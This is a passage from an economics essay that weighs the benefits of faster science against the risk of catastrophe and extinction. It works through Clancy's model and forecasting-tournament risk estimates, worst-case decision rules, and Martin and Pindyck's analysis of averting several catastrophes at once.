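Clancy estimates that a year of science raises later incomes by 0.25%. He values a year of life at twice yearly consumption, which makes x about 0.125%. Science also lengthens lives enough to make y about 0.26%, so d* is about 0.19% a year. Using Jones's value of six instead of two would reduce x to about 0.04% and d* to about 0.15%. Most of the estimated benefit of science therefore comes from longer lives rather than higher incomes.

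His full baseline model gives a break-even danger of about 0.15% a year. It also measures the return on science, by comparing the average dollar spent on research with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. With no time of perils, the dollar of research does 331 times as much good. (Clancy's preferred model has a more realistic account of health and gives a return of roughly 70.)

Clancy takes his estimates of the danger from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people debated long-run risks. Half were superforecasters, people with a good record in short-term forecasting tournaments, and half were specialists. The two groups still disagreed after arguing with each other. The first row of the table gives their median forecasts, and the other rows give figures he derived from the tournament.

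| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 of an engineered pandemic that kills over 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% |
| Extra yearly chance of death in the time of perils | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Yearly risk of extinction from an engineered virus | 0.0002% | 0.0228% |
| Return on science, leaving out extinction | 326 | 239 |

If we leave out extinction, science is clearly worth having on either group's figures. The specialists' estimate of the extra death rate is equivalent to another 2021, the worst year of the Covid-19 pandemic, every two and a half years, but even that is only a quarter of the rate at which the harms of science would cancel out its benefits.

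The risk of extinction can reverse this conclusion. In one version of Clancy's model, using the specialists' estimates, faster science does more harm than good if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. One more year at a 0.0228% risk of losing such a future means an expected loss of only about eight days of the whole world's welfare, but that is enough to cancel the benefits. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk is more than a hundred times lower, so the future would have to be worth more than about 10,000 years of present welfare for faster science to do more harm than good.

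Giving the specialists a little weight brings the answer much closer to theirs. Someone who gave the superforecasters a 90% chance of being right and the specialists a 10% chance would put the yearly extinction risk at about 0.0025%. Faster science would then fail the test if the future were worth more than roughly 900 years. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, and only 14 biosecurity specialists took part. But to set extinction aside, a reader who agrees with him would still need to be very confident in the superforecasters or expect a fairly short future.

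The calculation also assumes that faster science starts the danger sooner without ending it sooner. In Clancy's example, academic biology makes engineered viruses possible, while AI companies develop defences against them on their own schedule, so speeding up biology would add a year of danger. If faster biology also brought the defences forward, people would spend no extra time in danger, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for acceleration might apply. Both groups of forecasters expect the yearly risk of engineered pandemics to fall after 2050, though Clancy warns that the forecasts are noisy.

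Other estimates differ at least as widely. In 2020, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, including one in ten from AI. Clancy converts the remaining non-AI risk, one in 15, to about 0.08% a year. That is 400 times the superforecasters' figure for engineered viruses, although it also covers other dangers. For AI, the 2026 figures range from 15–20% in Growiec and Prettner's examples to 75% in Gan's scenario of development at full speed. With a break-even risk of 30%, going ahead would be justified at the lower figures but not at 75%.

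### Choosing without agreed odds

A government that can't settle on an average may prefer a robust rule, one that gives acceptable results over a range of probabilities. Suppose the slower path is worth 100, a successful transition is worth 200, and experts agree only that the risk of extinction is between 5% and 60%. The expected value of going ahead is then between 80 and 190.

Maximin, the worst-case rule that Dourado called minimax, favours holding back, because holding back is worth 100 and going ahead could be worth only 80. Another rule, minimax regret, favours the option with the smallest possible shortfall from the best choice, judged by its worst case. Going ahead could turn out at most 20 worse than holding back, while holding back could turn out 90 worse, so this rule favours the transition. Neither rule needs a single probability, but someone still has to choose the range. If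 the upper limit were 45% instead of 60%, going ahead would be worth at least 110, and maximin would favour it too.

Worst-case rules can also block protective technology. A new method for making vaccines quickly might carry a risk of up to 5% of causing a catastrophe but remove a background risk of up to 30%. A regulator who considers only the worst case for the new method will ban it, mistakenly treating the existing world as safe. If the regulator also considers the worst case without it, they will compare a 95% chance of survival with a 70% chance and approve it. But this comparison can also favour a reckless launch if someone exaggerates the background risk.

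Koh and Sanguanmoo use a worst-case rule for a narrower problem. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, the regulator doesn't know how a company learns about its technology, and looks for the policy that does best if the company's way of learning is the worst one for society.

The fixed tax changes the company's decision about when to stop as little as possible, so the regulator can still treat stopping as a sign of bad news. The hard quota limits the experiments of a company that never becomes pessimistic. Together they make the policy robust to uncertainty about how a company learns, but they do not settle the dispute between the superforecasters and the specialists about how likely a catastrophe is.

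### Several catastrophes at once

The calculations so far treat each danger separately. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this can give wrong answers even when the probabilities are known. They object that studies of climate catastrophe usually consider it alone, although pandemics, nuclear terrorism and other disasters could also do enormous damage.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a known future date unless people prevent them, and each will halve consumption. With γ = 2, a society that faced only one would give up to 33% of its consumption to prevent it. If the other is also coming, the figure rises to 40%, because people will be poorer and each unit of consumption will matter more to them. The society would give up at most 60% to prevent both, rather than 80%, because the first sacrifice makes the second more painful.

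Suppose that preventing either catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes the test on its own, since preventing one catastrophe is worth 40%. But once people have paid for one, preventing the other is worth only 33% of what they have left, so they should prevent one catastrophe and accept the other.

For a larger set of catastrophes, let w be the share of consumption that people would give up to avert a particular one, and τ the share it would actually cost. For γ above 1, Martin and Pindyck convert these into utility with

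B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1

The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

(1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s)

The benefits of averting several catastrophes add together, while the costs multiply. In one example with γ = 2, averting catastrophe A is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it, while averting either B or C is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth.

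| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| A only | 1.33 |
| A, B and C | 1.37 |
| B and C | 1.41 |

If the society could avert only one catastrophe, it should choose A, yet the best plan leaves A out. A government that worked down the list from the most worthwhile project would therefore choose the wrong projects. Many small projects can also add up to a large sacrifice. If each is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, the society should carry out about 17 of them when γ is 2, but only about six when γ is 4. With logarithmic utility, the society can judge each project separately.

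The same reasoning applies to a society that gives up growth for safety. Refusing one profitable but dangerous technology leaves people poorer than they would have been, which makes it harder to justify refusing the next. But Martin and Pindyck model catastrophes that reduce consumption and leave survivors. The benefits of prevention can combine differently when the danger is extinction.

Suppose two independent dangers each carry an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, welfare is constant and the discount rate is 0.1%. The future is then worth 333 years of present welfare. Removing either danger raises this to 500 years, and removing both raises it to 1,000. The first removal adds 167 years and the second adds 500, because people saved from one danger gain less if the other may still kill them. A transition that removed one danger would have a break-even risk of 33% while the other remained,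 but 50% if the other had already gone. A government that assessed the two dangers separately would value each removal at 167 years and might reject both as not worth the cost, although removing both would add 667 years.
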